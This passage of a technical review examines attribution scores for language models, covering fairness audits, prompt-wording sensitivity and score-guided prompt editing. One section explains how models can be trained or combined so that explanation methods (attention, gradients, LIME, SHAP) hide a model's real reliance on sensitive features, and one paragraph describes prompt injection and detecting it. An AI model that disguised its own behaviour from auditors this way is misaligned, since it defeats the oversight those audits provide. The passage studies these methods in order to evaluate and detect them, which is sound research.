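| Measure, in percentage points | No penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Disparity in false positives | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Disparity in false negatives | 8.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
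| Average individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The penalty greatly reduced the largest disparity but increased two smaller ones, and accuracy fell from 79.0% to between 77.7% and 78.6%. Several published figures are identical for different measures, which may be a copying error. Each row uses the value of α that worked best for that measure, so the table doesn't show what a single model would achieve on all four measures.

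Combining the penalty with other debiasing methods reduced individual unfairness further. For race, unfairness fell to 0.000 with a penalty on input times gradient and training data balanced across groups and labels. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of these combined models, and without it the figure means little, because a model that gives every comment the same label would also have an unfairness of zero.

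### Models trained to hide their reliance on sensitive words

Penalising scores can also hide bias. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, had already used extra training to penalise the gradient of a sensitive feature, but chose the strength of the penalty to preserve the model's predictions rather than to make the model fairer. In the income dataset, one of four tabular datasets they used, SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) placed gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the extra training and for almost nobody afterwards. Five other methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, gave similar results.

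Depending on the dataset and feature, the models became fairer, became less fair or stayed about the same. They were more accurate than models trained with the sensitive feature held constant, which suggests that they still used it. Disguising this use lowered accuracy on the income data by almost 3 points and changed about 10% of the predictions.

Attention weights are even easier to manipulate. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to tell biographies of surgeons from those of other physicians, using data in which most surgeons were men. They added the penalty

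−λ × log(1 − total attention on gendered words),

which grows as the model pays more attention to words such as "she" and "Mr". With BERT, average attention to these words fell from 13.9% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Without the gendered words, accuracy was 95.0%, so the model was still using them.

A model can rely on a word that gets little attention because the word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its content. A weight of 0.001 on content of size 1,000 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on content of size 2. Pruthi and colleagues saw content grow in this way in a simple network. In a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, information about gender moved to neighbouring words instead. Three graduate students who saw the recurrent network's normal attention weights said that gender had influenced 66% of its predictions. When they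 saw the manipulated weights, they said that gender had influenced none of them.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the artificial inputs that these methods create to compute explanations. They combined a biased model, a harmless model and a detector that classifies inputs as real or artificial. The biased model handles inputs classified as real, and the harmless model handles the rest. On criminal justice data, the biased model used only race. LIME nevertheless ranked an irrelevant feature first for every person in the test set, and SHAP did so for 84%. The combined system made the same decisions as the biased model in every case when built to fool LIME, and in 91% of cases when built to fool SHAP.

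These experiments used tabular data, but deleting words from a comment also leaves broken text that a detector could learn to recognise. Swapping the group mentioned in a natural comment usually produces another natural comment, so the biased model would still process it and its output would show the bias. However, a developer who knew the test comments in advance could prepare for them.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged BERT with a small network that hardly affects the predictions but has very large gradients for chosen words. On the biographies, the first word had the largest gradient score in 6% of cases before the merger and 97% after it, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Integrated gradients barely changed, because they add up to changes in the output, which the small network hardly affects. On film reviews, however,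 when the original network's gradients had also been reduced, the first word had the highest integrated gradients score in 48% of cases, up from 2%.

### Which methods still found bias after the penalty

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues applied their bias detectors to the BERT models they had trained with penalties on race words. Attention weights became much worse at detecting biased predictions, especially when the penalty had also used attention. Integrated gradients got worse when the penalty had used gradients. Removal effects and the lengths of plain gradients detected biased predictions about as well as before, and sometimes better.

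They suggest that their results differ from those of Dimanov and colleagues because the earlier study looked only at the size of the scores. A penalty can make all the scores on sensitive words small, while the most biased predictions still have the largest ones. An auditor who can rank thousands of one model's predictions by these scores may therefore find the bias, but a user who sees one small score would be misled.

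This is encouraging, but the test didn't involve a dishonest developer. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues chose these models because the penalty had made them fairer, and nobody tried to preserve the bias while hiding it. The test also covered only racial bias in BERT, and it didn't include Slack and colleagues' detector or the merged network.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a check that doesn't use artificial inputs. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar in those features, and tests whether the model made the same decision about them. If a model decides by race, matching people by race predicts its decisions, but matching them by an irrelevant feature doesn't. The check detected every disguised explanation in their experiments, which used only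 tabular data. However, a proxy for race would also predict the decisions, so the check can't always establish whether a model uses race or the proxy. It is also unclear how to match free text on a few words.

### What scores add when swapping is cheap

Swapping is usually the better test for a known list of sensitive words, as it was for the names in the hiring example. It requires only the model's output probabilities and one extra run per alternative group. Each swap should take about as long as the fastest method in the study, which needs a single pass and took 0.07 seconds per comment with Qwen3-4B. Computing a gradient took 0.24 seconds and requires access to the whole network, while computing removal effects for every word took 4.2 seconds. Removing only the sensitive word is faster, but it takes as many runs as a swap between two groups.

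Attribution scores are more useful when a sensitive word has no obvious replacement. For example, changing "Jewish" to "Muslim" in a comment about a synagogue produces an odd text, and that oddness may affect the model's output. One gradient calculation also scores every word in the text, so the scores can suggest other words to swap.

The list of sensitive words doesn't have to be complete. When Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues computed scores only for pronouns such as "he" and "her", but measured unfairness with 222 words per gender, the scores detected bias almost as well. But every comment in their study named a group explicitly. They cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues that found hate speech detectors biased against African-American English. A comment in that dialect may contain no word about race, and so no listed word to score or swap. *COFT* (2026), which masks sensitive words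 to make a model's reasoning fairer, has the same limitation, and recommends a separate detector for cues such as names, family roles and phrases linked to social class.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines explanations that five language models wrote about decisions in four high-risk areas, with people's protected attributes included, withheld or swapped. Withholding the attributes didn't remove all the differences between groups, because some came from other facts about the people.

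If the cue is spread over many words, each word may have a small score even though together they have a large effect. Some personas in prompts similarly have small scores but large effects on the answer. A model can also be unfair without using the sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues describe a model that ignores age but rejects the only young person who deserves a good outcome and accepts both older people who do. Age correctly gets a score of zero, and changing a person's age would not change the model's decision, but the error rates for the two age groups are as unequal as they can be.

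Comparing error rates can reveal such differences if the tester knows each person's group from another source. In Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues' results for religion, swapping the group changed BERT's probabilities by only 1.3 points on average, but the disparity in accuracy was 18 points. The named religion alone can hardly explain such a large disparity. The comments about one religion may have been harder to classify, or BERT may have responded to other words associated with it. To find out, the tester would have to compare comments of equal difficulty and vary those other words too.

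## Audits of how much an answer depends on the wording of the prompt

Swapping the group named in a comment changes only one word of the prompt. The rest of the prompt, including its punctuation and layout, can also change the answer and may change the effect of the swap. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, used Shapley values to measure how much of an answer comes from the facts in a question and how much from how the question is written.

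The setting is market research, where some researchers use language models to stand in for customers. The 2026 revision tests four open-weight models: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. In the main example, the model chooses between a five-hour flight for $200 (flight A) and a two-hour flight for $350 (flight B), and the prompt ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The full set has 16 questions about flights with different prices and travel times, 16 about hotels and 16 about smartphones. The models answer without reasoning first, and the target is the logit difference between "A" and "B", which Mohammadi calls the log-odds of "A".

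### Edits that shouldn't matter

Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.438. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised this to 0.531, making the cheaper flight the more likely answer, and adding a fifth brought it to exactly 0.500. For Gemma 4 12B, five blank lines lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Repeating the same question would not reveal this sensitivity, because the probabilities change only when the text does. Mohammadi selected these two cases as illustrations, but adding blank lines changed the log-odds on all 16 flight questions for three of the four models.

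Mohammadi compares the effects of wording changes with that of a real change by computing a Shapley value for each edit. This "edit game" has ten edits that should make no difference to the answer, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon, and an eleventh that switches flight A's price between $200 and $350. Each model answers all 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact. Every combination is also a complete question that someone might have written, which avoids the broken text that deleting words produces.

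For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten harmless edits together got more credit than the price change on half of the flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change got more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions. These comparisons depend on how many edits one includes. A single edit usually mattered much less than the price. With Muse Glimmer, the median size of the Shapley value ranged from 0.04 to 0.33 across the edits, compared with 1.51 for the price.

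Even so, the edits could change a study's conclusions. The dollar value of saving an hour of travel, estimated from Muse Glimmer's choices, was $61 with the original wording but ranged from $47 to $86 across the 1,024 combinations of the ten edits.

### How much credit the prices get

The "word game" divides the answer to one question among the pieces of its prompt. The flight prompt has 49 pieces, of which four are the prices and travel times and the rest are other words, punctuation marks and line breaks. In the baseline, an underscore replaces each word. Mohammadi adds the pieces back one at a time in 1,000 random orders and averages the change in log-odds that each piece causes. The attribute share is then

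attribute share = (sum of the sizes of the four values' scores) / (sum of the sizes of all 49 scores).

For Muse Glimmer's answer to the main example, the share was 11.2%. The most influential piece was the "B" at the end of the answer instruction, which scored −1.30 (negative scores are towards flight B). Across the 16 flight questions, the median share was 8.6% for Muse Glimmer, 19.1% for Qwen, 26.3% for Gemma 4 12B and 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. The highest median for any product was 40.1%, for Gemma 4 31B on smartphones.

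These low shares don't show that the models neglect prices. If all 49 pieces had equal scores, the four values would make up only 8.2% of the total. In ten of the flight questions, one flight is better in at least one respect and worse in none. All four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9.

Mohammadi concludes that Muse Glimmer's answer depends more on how it was told to answer than on the flights. That is true only relative to a prompt full of underscores, which contains no instruction to answer with a letter. The instruction is identical in all 16 questions, so it can't by itself explain why a model picks A in one and B in another. A different price would be a more natural baseline for learning how a model responds to prices, as a different name was in the hiring example.

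### Where removal effects and Shapley values disagree

For each piece, Mohammadi reports its effect when added alone to the underscores, its Shapley value, and its removal effect. The table shows some of these values for Muse Glimmer on the main example. Positive values favour the cheaper flight, A.

| Piece of the prompt | Added alone | Shapley value | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | +0.25 | +0.19 | +1.88 |
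| "5 hours" (flight A) | +0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.25 | −0.03 | +1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | +0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.12 | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "B." in the instruction | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |

The removal effects of the prices and times have the signs expected of a sensible customer. For example, flight B's high price favours flight A. But the Shapley value of that price is close to zero and has the opposite sign, because it averages over many prompts in which "$350" appears among underscores with little context to show what it refers to. Computing the attribute share from removal effects instead of Shapley values raises it from 11.2% to about 25%.

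An edit can also have a Shapley value near zero because its effects in different combinations cancel out. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when the other nine had already been made. The edit's Shapley value among the ten was −0.08, close to the zero that an edit with no effect in any combination would have.

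The word scores also predicted poorly which edits would change the answer. Mohammadi ranked the ten edits by the size of their effects and by the scores of the words they touched. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.07 to 0.27, depending on the model.

### How grouping changes the shares

The attribute share depends heavily on how one divides the prompt into units. These are the medians for Qwen on the flight questions:

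| Units | Number of units | Attribute share |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 49 | 19.1% |
| Phrases, such as "costs $200" | 10 | 40.8% |
| The four values, with everything else as one unit | 5 | 64.7% |

Scoring whole phrases raises the price's share because the score of "costs $200" includes the contribution of "costs". Merging everything else into one unit raises it mainly because positive and negative scores cancel. For example, if a price scores +1 and two other words score +2 and −2, the price's share of the total absolute score is 1/5, or 20%. If the two words don't interact with anything, merging them gives a unit that scores zero, and the price's share becomes 100%. When words do interact, merging them can also lower the share.

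Other choices mattered less. Removing the underscores or replacing them with random tokens, or using probabilities instead of log-odds, kept Qwen's median between 16.4% and 24.6%. The finding that prices and times get less than half of the credit therefore holds fairly well for single words, but it reverses for the coarsest grouping.

### An effect that reverses between wordings

Mohammadi also tested a sales trick, writing "costs only $200" instead of "costs $200". With the original wording of the main example, "only" raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. From this wording alone, a researcher would report that the framing affects the model as it does people.

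Mohammadi then added "only" to all 1,024 combinations of the ten harmless edits. The word raised the probability of the cheaper flight in 347 of them, left it unchanged in 248 and lowered it in 429. The average effect on the log-odds was −0.01. These counts don't distinguish tiny changes from large ones, and the wordings are all variations on one question, but they show that the first result depended partly on how the prompt was phrased. With the two Gemma models, "only" lowered the probability in 994 and 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, so the same test can also show that an effect is stable.

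Measurements of bias may also depend on the wording of the prompt. If replacing "Emily" with "Greg" makes a model more likely to recommend hiring, the effect might disappear or reverse when the job description has a different layout. Mohammadi didn't test names, so it is unclear how often this happens. If a company always uses the same prompt, its applicants face the effect measured with that prompt. But a claim that the model favours men in general needs tests with many wordings, with the spread of effects reported as well as the average. If half the wordings favour Emily and half favour Greg by the same amount, the average bias is zero even though the name affects the recommendation with every wording.

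### A persona with a small score and a large effect

Researchers often describe the customer they want a model to imitate. Adding the sentence "You are a consumer" before the main example lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a fall of about 2.1 in log-odds. However, the word-level attribution gave the sentence only 1.0% of the credit.

One reason is that the Shapley value averages the sentence's effect over incomplete versions of the question, where the sentence may have little effect or the opposite effect. Another is that the baseline replaces the sentence with underscores but keeps the system message, a separate block of text before the user's question. If the presence of a system message itself changes the answer, the Shapley value leaves out that part of the effect.

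The persona also changed the influence of other words. The prices and travel times got 33.5% of the question's credit with the persona and 21.2% without it. The persona's score alone doesn't show this change. A sentence that mentions a user's religion could likewise score near zero and still change the answer, so an auditor should run the prompt with and without that sentence.

### When the explanation changes but the answer doesn't

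Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied sensitivity to wording in 50 open-weight models. They divide the output among combinations of words. The basic formula for the effect of a combination S is

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

In the earlier film review, "good" alone has an effect of +2 and "not" alone −1. The effect of the combination is −2 − 2 − (−1) + 0 = −3. A Shapley value splits each combination's effect equally among its words, which gives "good" 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, as before.

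Qin and colleagues changed only the formatting of multiple-choice questions. When they changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs, a model switched from the correct option to a wrong one. The effect of "lay" and "eggs" together barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" together fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

When formatting changed the answer, about half of the important combinations changed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. When the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important combinations still changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. A correct answer can therefore have quite different explanations under two formats that mean the same thing.

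Scores for single words are probably steadier than this. The formula for a combination of k words adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent and equal in size, the error in the result is √(2ᵏ) times as large, or four times for four words. This may partly explain why the largest combinations were the least stable. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to formatting, and including even one worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity.

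Prompt effects can be linked more directly to correctness when the question has a known answer. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, gave Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B the sum "3+2=" in 8,192 different prompts. Each prompt had one of seven instructions or none, plus any combination of ten solved sums, five of which were wrong. Regressions on these components explained 72% and 77% of the variation in a score based on the probability of "5". Wrong examples made the correct answer less likely, but correct examples didn't always help. The effects of good and bad instructions were also inconsistent, so one can't infer whether a component helps or hurts from whether its content is right.

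### What a single map can support

Importance scores often appear as a map of one prompt, with each token coloured by its score. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) include such maps in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a study of diabetes risk. They asked four models to classify patients as "HIGH" or "LOW" risk, and varied a sentence in the prompt about how serious a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

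The maps show one high-risk patient at three layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Each token's score is the model's internal state at that token multiplied by its gradient, much as input times gradient does with embeddings. Adding a sentence that sets the two costs equal shifted the scores of several tokens, including the patient's glucose reading of "148", from supporting "HIGH" towards supporting "LOW". Liu and colleagues describe the maps as illustrations, not a statistical test.

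Such a map shows only that a linear estimate of certain tokens' contributions changed for one model, patient, prompt and layer. It doesn't show that a higher glucose reading would have lowered the predicted risk. Testing that would require changing "148" to, say, "180" in both prompts and comparing the outputs. The map also depends on the layer chosen. In the middle layers, the state at "148" also contains information from earlier tokens, so its score isn't only about the number. At the last layer, the map is necessarily almost blank because only the final position feeds the prediction from there.

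The study's main evidence is the models' outputs for 768 patients. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push predictions towards "HIGH", and raising the cost of a false alarm should push them towards "LOW". Liu and colleagues tested this with three phrasings of the cost sentence. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed, and both used the original phrasing. An attribution map of one patient under one phrasing could not have revealed this dependence on wording. With Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, raising the cost of a missed case moved predictions towards "HIGH" for 94% of patients under the original phrasing, but for only 0.3% under one of the paraphrases.

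### What an audit costs and what it should report

The cost of an audit depends on the question. These are Mohammadi's figures for one flight question:

| Analysis | Prompts to run |
|---|---|
| One change, with and without | 2 |
| The four values and one unit for everything else | 32 |
| Ten phrases | 1,024 |
| Ten harmless edits and a price change | 2,048 |
| All 49 pieces, in 1,000 random orders | 50,000 |

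The whole study needed 25.7 million prompts. With many commercial models, an auditor can't see the probabilities of both letters and would have to estimate them by sampling the answer to each prompt many times, which multiplies the cost.

Mohammadi recommends starting with single changes to the prompt and continuing only if they don't answer the question. For most questions about bias or correctness, repeating single changes under several wordings seems a better use of 2,000 runs than dividing credit among every word. Researchers should also decide in advance which edits merely reword the question and which should change the answer. Otherwise they can easily keep whichever wording gives the result they hoped for, which Mohammadi calls prompt hacking.

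A reported share means little without the units, the baseline, the target and the uncertainty from random sampling. Mohammadi's results also show why each Shapley value should be reported with the effect of removing the piece and the effect of adding it alone. Numerical error should be reported too, because Qwen's log-odds for the same prompt differed by up to 0.31 between ways of running the model that should have been equivalent. That difference is larger than the effects of many single edits.

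## Experiments that use the scores to change the input

Even if scores don't measure correctness, they might help someone improve a prompt, for instance by showing which paragraph to cut or which word to rephrase. Testing this requires comparing edits guided by the scores with the same kind of edits made without them, such as deleting random passages or asking a language model to rewrite the prompt. Shortening or rewording a prompt can improve the output whichever words one changes, so an improvement alone doesn't show that the scores helped. Many experiments leave out this comparison.

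### Removing text the model barely used

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to shorten the documents in a prompt:

1. Have the model answer the question using all the documents.
2. Score each sentence for its influence on that answer, using 256 model runs.
3. Keep only the highest-scoring text and have the model answer again.

One experiment tested Llama 3 8B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, before and after pruning the input to its highest-scoring parts. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several short documents, it kept every document that contained one of the top 2 to 16 sentences. For Natural Questions, which supplies a Wikipedia article, it kept only the top 8 to 128 sentences. On both datasets, the model's answers overlapped more with the reference answers after pruning.

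The improvement may seem surprising because the scores describe the first answer, so if that answer was wrong, the kept sentences are the ones that led to it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Pruning can't help if the model relied on the wrong sentences, but it can help if the model found the right sentences and misread them because other text distracted it. They take the improvement as a sign that the second kind occurs.

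But if irrelevant text causes a misreading, it should score high, and pruning should keep it. One possible explanation is that the distraction is spread over many sentences. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.80, and each of 40 irrelevant sentences raises its log-odds by 0.05. Removing one sentence lowers the probability only to 0.79, but removing all 40 lowers it to 0.35. ContextCite's LASSO step would set most of these small scores to zero.

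Pruning can also make an error harder to correct. A sentence that contradicts the model's answer makes that answer less likely, so it gets a negative score and is among the first removed. If the answer is wrong, the removed sentence may be the one that would have corrected it.

The experiment had no control that removed text without using the scores. On HotpotQA, random removal would be easy to beat because it often deletes a necessary fact. A stronger control would keep the passages most similar to the question, as a search engine would. This requires neither a first answer nor attribution.

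Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, made the scoring much cheaper. Their method, AT2, computes a source's score as a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

score of source = sum over attention heads h of θ(h) × attention of head h to the source.

The coefficients θ(h) let some heads count more than others. AT2 learns them by predicting the effects of random removals, which takes about 64,000 model runs for 2,000 training examples. Scoring a new prompt then takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

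On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, keeping only AT2's top passages improved the answers. They improved more than when passages were chosen by average attention or by ContextCite's approach with 32 runs, which suggests that the quality of the scores matters. Supplying only the two passages the question required was also much better than supplying every passage, so the irrelevant passages did make the answers worse. But this experiment, too, did not compare AT2's passages with random passages or with passages similar to the question.

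Zhang and colleagues did include a baseline without informative scores. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from multiple-choice questions about long documents and measured accuracy. ABO (Attention Bias Optimization) is their attention-boosting method described earlier. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
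| 10% | 59.0% | 80.5% | 82.1% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 41.0% | 56.0% | 65.1% |
| 95% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 36.2% | 51.2% |

Equal scores don't rank the tokens, so the choice of tokens in the second column is effectively arbitrary. All the other methods did far better, although they assigned most of their score to irrelevant text in the password test.

The baseline is probably too weak, however. Guessing on a multiple-choice test should yield more than 0%, so the arbitrary removal probably destroyed the question or the answer options. A fairer control would remove text only from the documents. Accuracy also fell as more text was removed, so the experiment shows how much text the model can do without but doesn't show that pruning improves its answers. Pruning also doesn't save computation on a single question, because the model must first process the full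 text to produce the scores.

Attribution scores can help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a web page. Here the user needs to know which text influenced the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, and they suggest that a person inspect the top-ranked sentences. However, some sentence always ranks first, even when nothing was planted, so the ranking doesn't show whether an attack took place. In one test, the top-ranked sentence was from the original article and described a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise that article even without the planted text.

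### Blanking or replacing single words

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a model's output less toxic by editing the prompt. In 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text, they scored each token's influence on words from a list of toxic terms. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens with blanks and had Mistral-7B continue each prompt for 20 tokens. An automatic rater gave the original continuations an average toxicity of 0.53. The average fell to 0.24 with scores from ABO, 0.28 with AT2 and 0.41 with TokenSHAP.

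If each method blanked the same number of tokens, the differences show that the choice of tokens matters. But the comparison doesn't include blanking random tokens or deleting the prompt's toxic words, which requires only a list of such words. The ratings also don't measure whether the continuations still made sense. A prompt with its central words missing may produce harmless text because it no longer identifies its subject.

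In a second test, they replaced the highest-scoring token in each of 5,000 neutral prompts with the word "negative" or "positive".

| Method | Negative outputs after inserting "negative" | Positive outputs after inserting "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| AT2 | 69.3% | 66.7% |
| TokenSHAP | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| ABO | 89.7% | 81.5% |

This experiment has no control that puts the same word in a random position. Even inserting the word where AT2 chose raised the share of negative outputs by about 16 points, and some of that increase probably comes from the word itself, regardless of its position.

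### Rewriting search queries

In *Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting*, Garouani and Mothe (2026) use attribution scores to improve queries for a neural search model. For each query, they take the five documents the search model ranks highest and use integrated gradients to measure how much each query word contributed to the documents' relevance scores. They average each word's attribution scores across the five documents and give the averages to a language model, Mistral-7B, with instructions to keep the high-scoring words and clarify the low-scoring ones. The search model then runs the new query.

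Guided rewriting doesn't treat low-scoring words as irrelevant, since they may express something that matters to the user but that the search model fails to use. In the query "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" scored 0.648 and "chicken" 0.217, while every other word scored below 0.02. Keeping only the top words gives "chicken nuggets", which loses the question, whereas the guided rewrite was "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?"

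The experiment has the right kind of control, in which the same language model rewrites the queries without seeing any scores. The table gives nDCG@10, which measures how well relevant documents are ranked within the first ten results, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Search model and subject | Original query | Top words only | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
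| SPLADE, medicine | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| SPLADE, finance | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| SPLADE, science | 0.677 | 0.309 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| TCT-ColBERT, medicine | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| TCT-ColBERT, finance | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
| TCT-ColBERT, science | – | 0.066 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

The dash replaces a value of 0.577, which looks like a copying error because the paper's figures for the original queries in that setting are identical to those for another measure, mean average precision. The reported gain of up to 10% over the original queries with TCT-ColBERT depends on this value. On mean average precision, the gain was under 3%, from 0.577 to 0.592.

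Rewriting queries with the scores beat rewriting without them in all six settings. The gain over the original query was much smaller, between −1% and +9% in the five settings with usable figures. Rewriting without scores made the queries worse, so the scores may have helped mainly by making the language model less likely to drop important words. Giving the model shuffled scores, or telling it to keep the nouns, would test this. A stronger language model might also harm the queries less without scores.

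The instructions also wrongly describe a high score as meaning that a word contributed to "retrieval effectiveness". The scores measure only how much each word contributed to the search model's choice of its current top five documents. If those documents are irrelevant, the highest-scoring word may be the one that caused the poor results, yet the instructions are to keep it. The method adds a modest amount of computation, with one call to the language model and a second search, and Garouani and Mothe describe the computation needed for the scores as negligible.

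### Why a score doesn't predict the effect of new wording

The scores for the chicken nuggets query don't cover the word "ingredients", which came from the language model. As with the names in the hiring example, a score from replacing a word with a blank doesn't predict the effect of replacing it with a different word. If "briefly" has a positive removal effect, "in one sentence" might work better than "briefly", and "tersely" might work worse.

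Most scores also describe the output the model has already produced. If that output is wrong, removing a high-scoring word should make the output less likely, but the model may then choose another wrong one, as in the masking test on benchmark errors. A new word can change the influence of the words around it, as the persona did in Mohammadi's flight questions, where word scores predicted the effects of edits poorly.

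*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) describes a system that shows users scores while they adjust a text. Each attribute of the text has a weight that the user can change, and highlights mark the output words that the attribute affected. The score of an output word is

probability of the word with all current weights / probability of the word with this attribute's weight set to zero.

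This score is a removal effect expressed as a ratio, although the paper calls it a Shapley attribution. It compares the current weight with zero, so it doesn't directly measure what a user would want to know before raising a weight from 0.6 to 0.8. The highlights are a good guide to that change if the effect grows steadily with the weight, but not if it levels off or reverses. The paper presents the highlights as useful indicators rather than causal explanations.

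### Searching over the parts of a prompt

A developer who uses the same instructions for thousands of questions can afford to test many edits. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, do this with a method called Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization, or HAPO. It divides a prompt into segments and scores each one on examples that the model answered wrongly:

score of segment k = average over these examples of (loss without k − loss with the full prompt).

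The loss measures how wrong an answer is, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. HAPO then blends the score with the scores from earlier rounds and with a record of how much past edits to the segment helped. It selects the top four segments and considers replacing, deleting, reordering or refining them, or inserting text. To decide which edit to try, it adds a bonus for rarely tried edits to each edit's average gain in accuracy so far:

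average gain + c × √(ln t / number of times tried),

where t is the current round and c sets the size of the bonus.

Unlike most importance scores, this one directly measures an effect on correctness, because the loss is computed from the right answers. But the formula gives odd results when the loss is either 0 or 1. The model got all these examples wrong, so the loss with the full prompt is always 1 and no segment can score above zero. If removing segment A fixes four of ten errors and removing segment B fixes none, A scores −0.4 and B scores 0. Taking the highest scores would select B, which did not contribute to the errors. The selection makes more sense if HAPO ranks scores by absolute value or uses a graded loss.

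The average also ignores questions the model already answers correctly. Removing a segment might fix four errors and cause twenty new ones. HAPO therefore tests edits on separate examples and tracks the share of previously correct answers that become wrong. It can stop if this share exceeds 10%.

Chen and colleagues tested HAPO with three models on four benchmarks. It had the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs and averaged 13.3 percentage points more than the prompt "Think step by step". It used about 2,080 model calls per task, compared with 453 for APE, a simpler prompt optimiser, and about 49,000 for OPRO, another optimiser. Some of the gain came from matching the expected answer format. On a task about how often something appears in an image, the average grade rose from 28.8 to 67.9 as HAPO added a worked example and rules about the answer's form.

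Another experiment compares HAPO's selection strategy with a "randomized" one, using GPT-4o on two tasks. HAPO's strategy reached 76.8% on questions about sports and 65.7% on questions about images, against 70.2% and 58.3% for the random strategy, and needed half as many rounds. This is better evidence than most of these experiments provide. However, HAPO's version also included an instruction for the model that writes the edits to analyse examples in a structured way. If the random version lacked that instruction, we can't attribute the whole difference to the scores.

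Attribution scores can also suggest which part of a prompt to focus on, without determining how to edit it. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that ask a language model to write a better optimisation algorithm. Such a prompt contains a task description, an example program with its performance score, and an instruction either to refine the program or to invent a new one. They used AttnLRP to measure how strongly each part influenced the generated code in six open models. Per token, the example program had the most influence in three models and ranked second to the instruction in the other three. The program's performance score had the least influence in all six.

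They concluded that the example program was the part to improve. Their method, BAG, starts from a known good algorithm instead of a random search program and returns to a small library of such algorithms every ten rounds. With 100 generated programs per problem, it had the best average rank among seven methods in five of six settings. On 24 continuous problems with GPT-5 Nano, its normalised performance was 0.89 and the next best method's was 0.73. Removing the best algorithms from the library greatly reduced performance.

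These results show that good example code helps, but they provide little evidence for attribution. BAG started with better material than the competing methods, which started from random search. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether putting the same effort into a low-scoring part, such as the task description, would have helped less. The scores also came from different models than BAG used. They didn't distinguish positive from negative influence, so an example that a model copies heavily will get a high score whether the example is good or bad.

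### Giving the scores to the model as hints

An earlier approach, AMPLIFY, leaves the question as it is and adds worked examples with hints based on importance scores. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023) describes four steps:

1. Choose a small proxy model whose scores are cheap to compute.
2. Select examples that are likely to correct the large model's mistakes.
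3. Score the words in these examples with the proxy model.
4. Put the examples in the prompt, each with its correct label and a hint based on the scores.

For a film review, a hint might list "gorgeous" and "witty" as the important words. The scores come from the proxy, so they don't explain the large model that reads them. A hint can help if it points to words that matter for the task, even if the large model would have relied on different ones.

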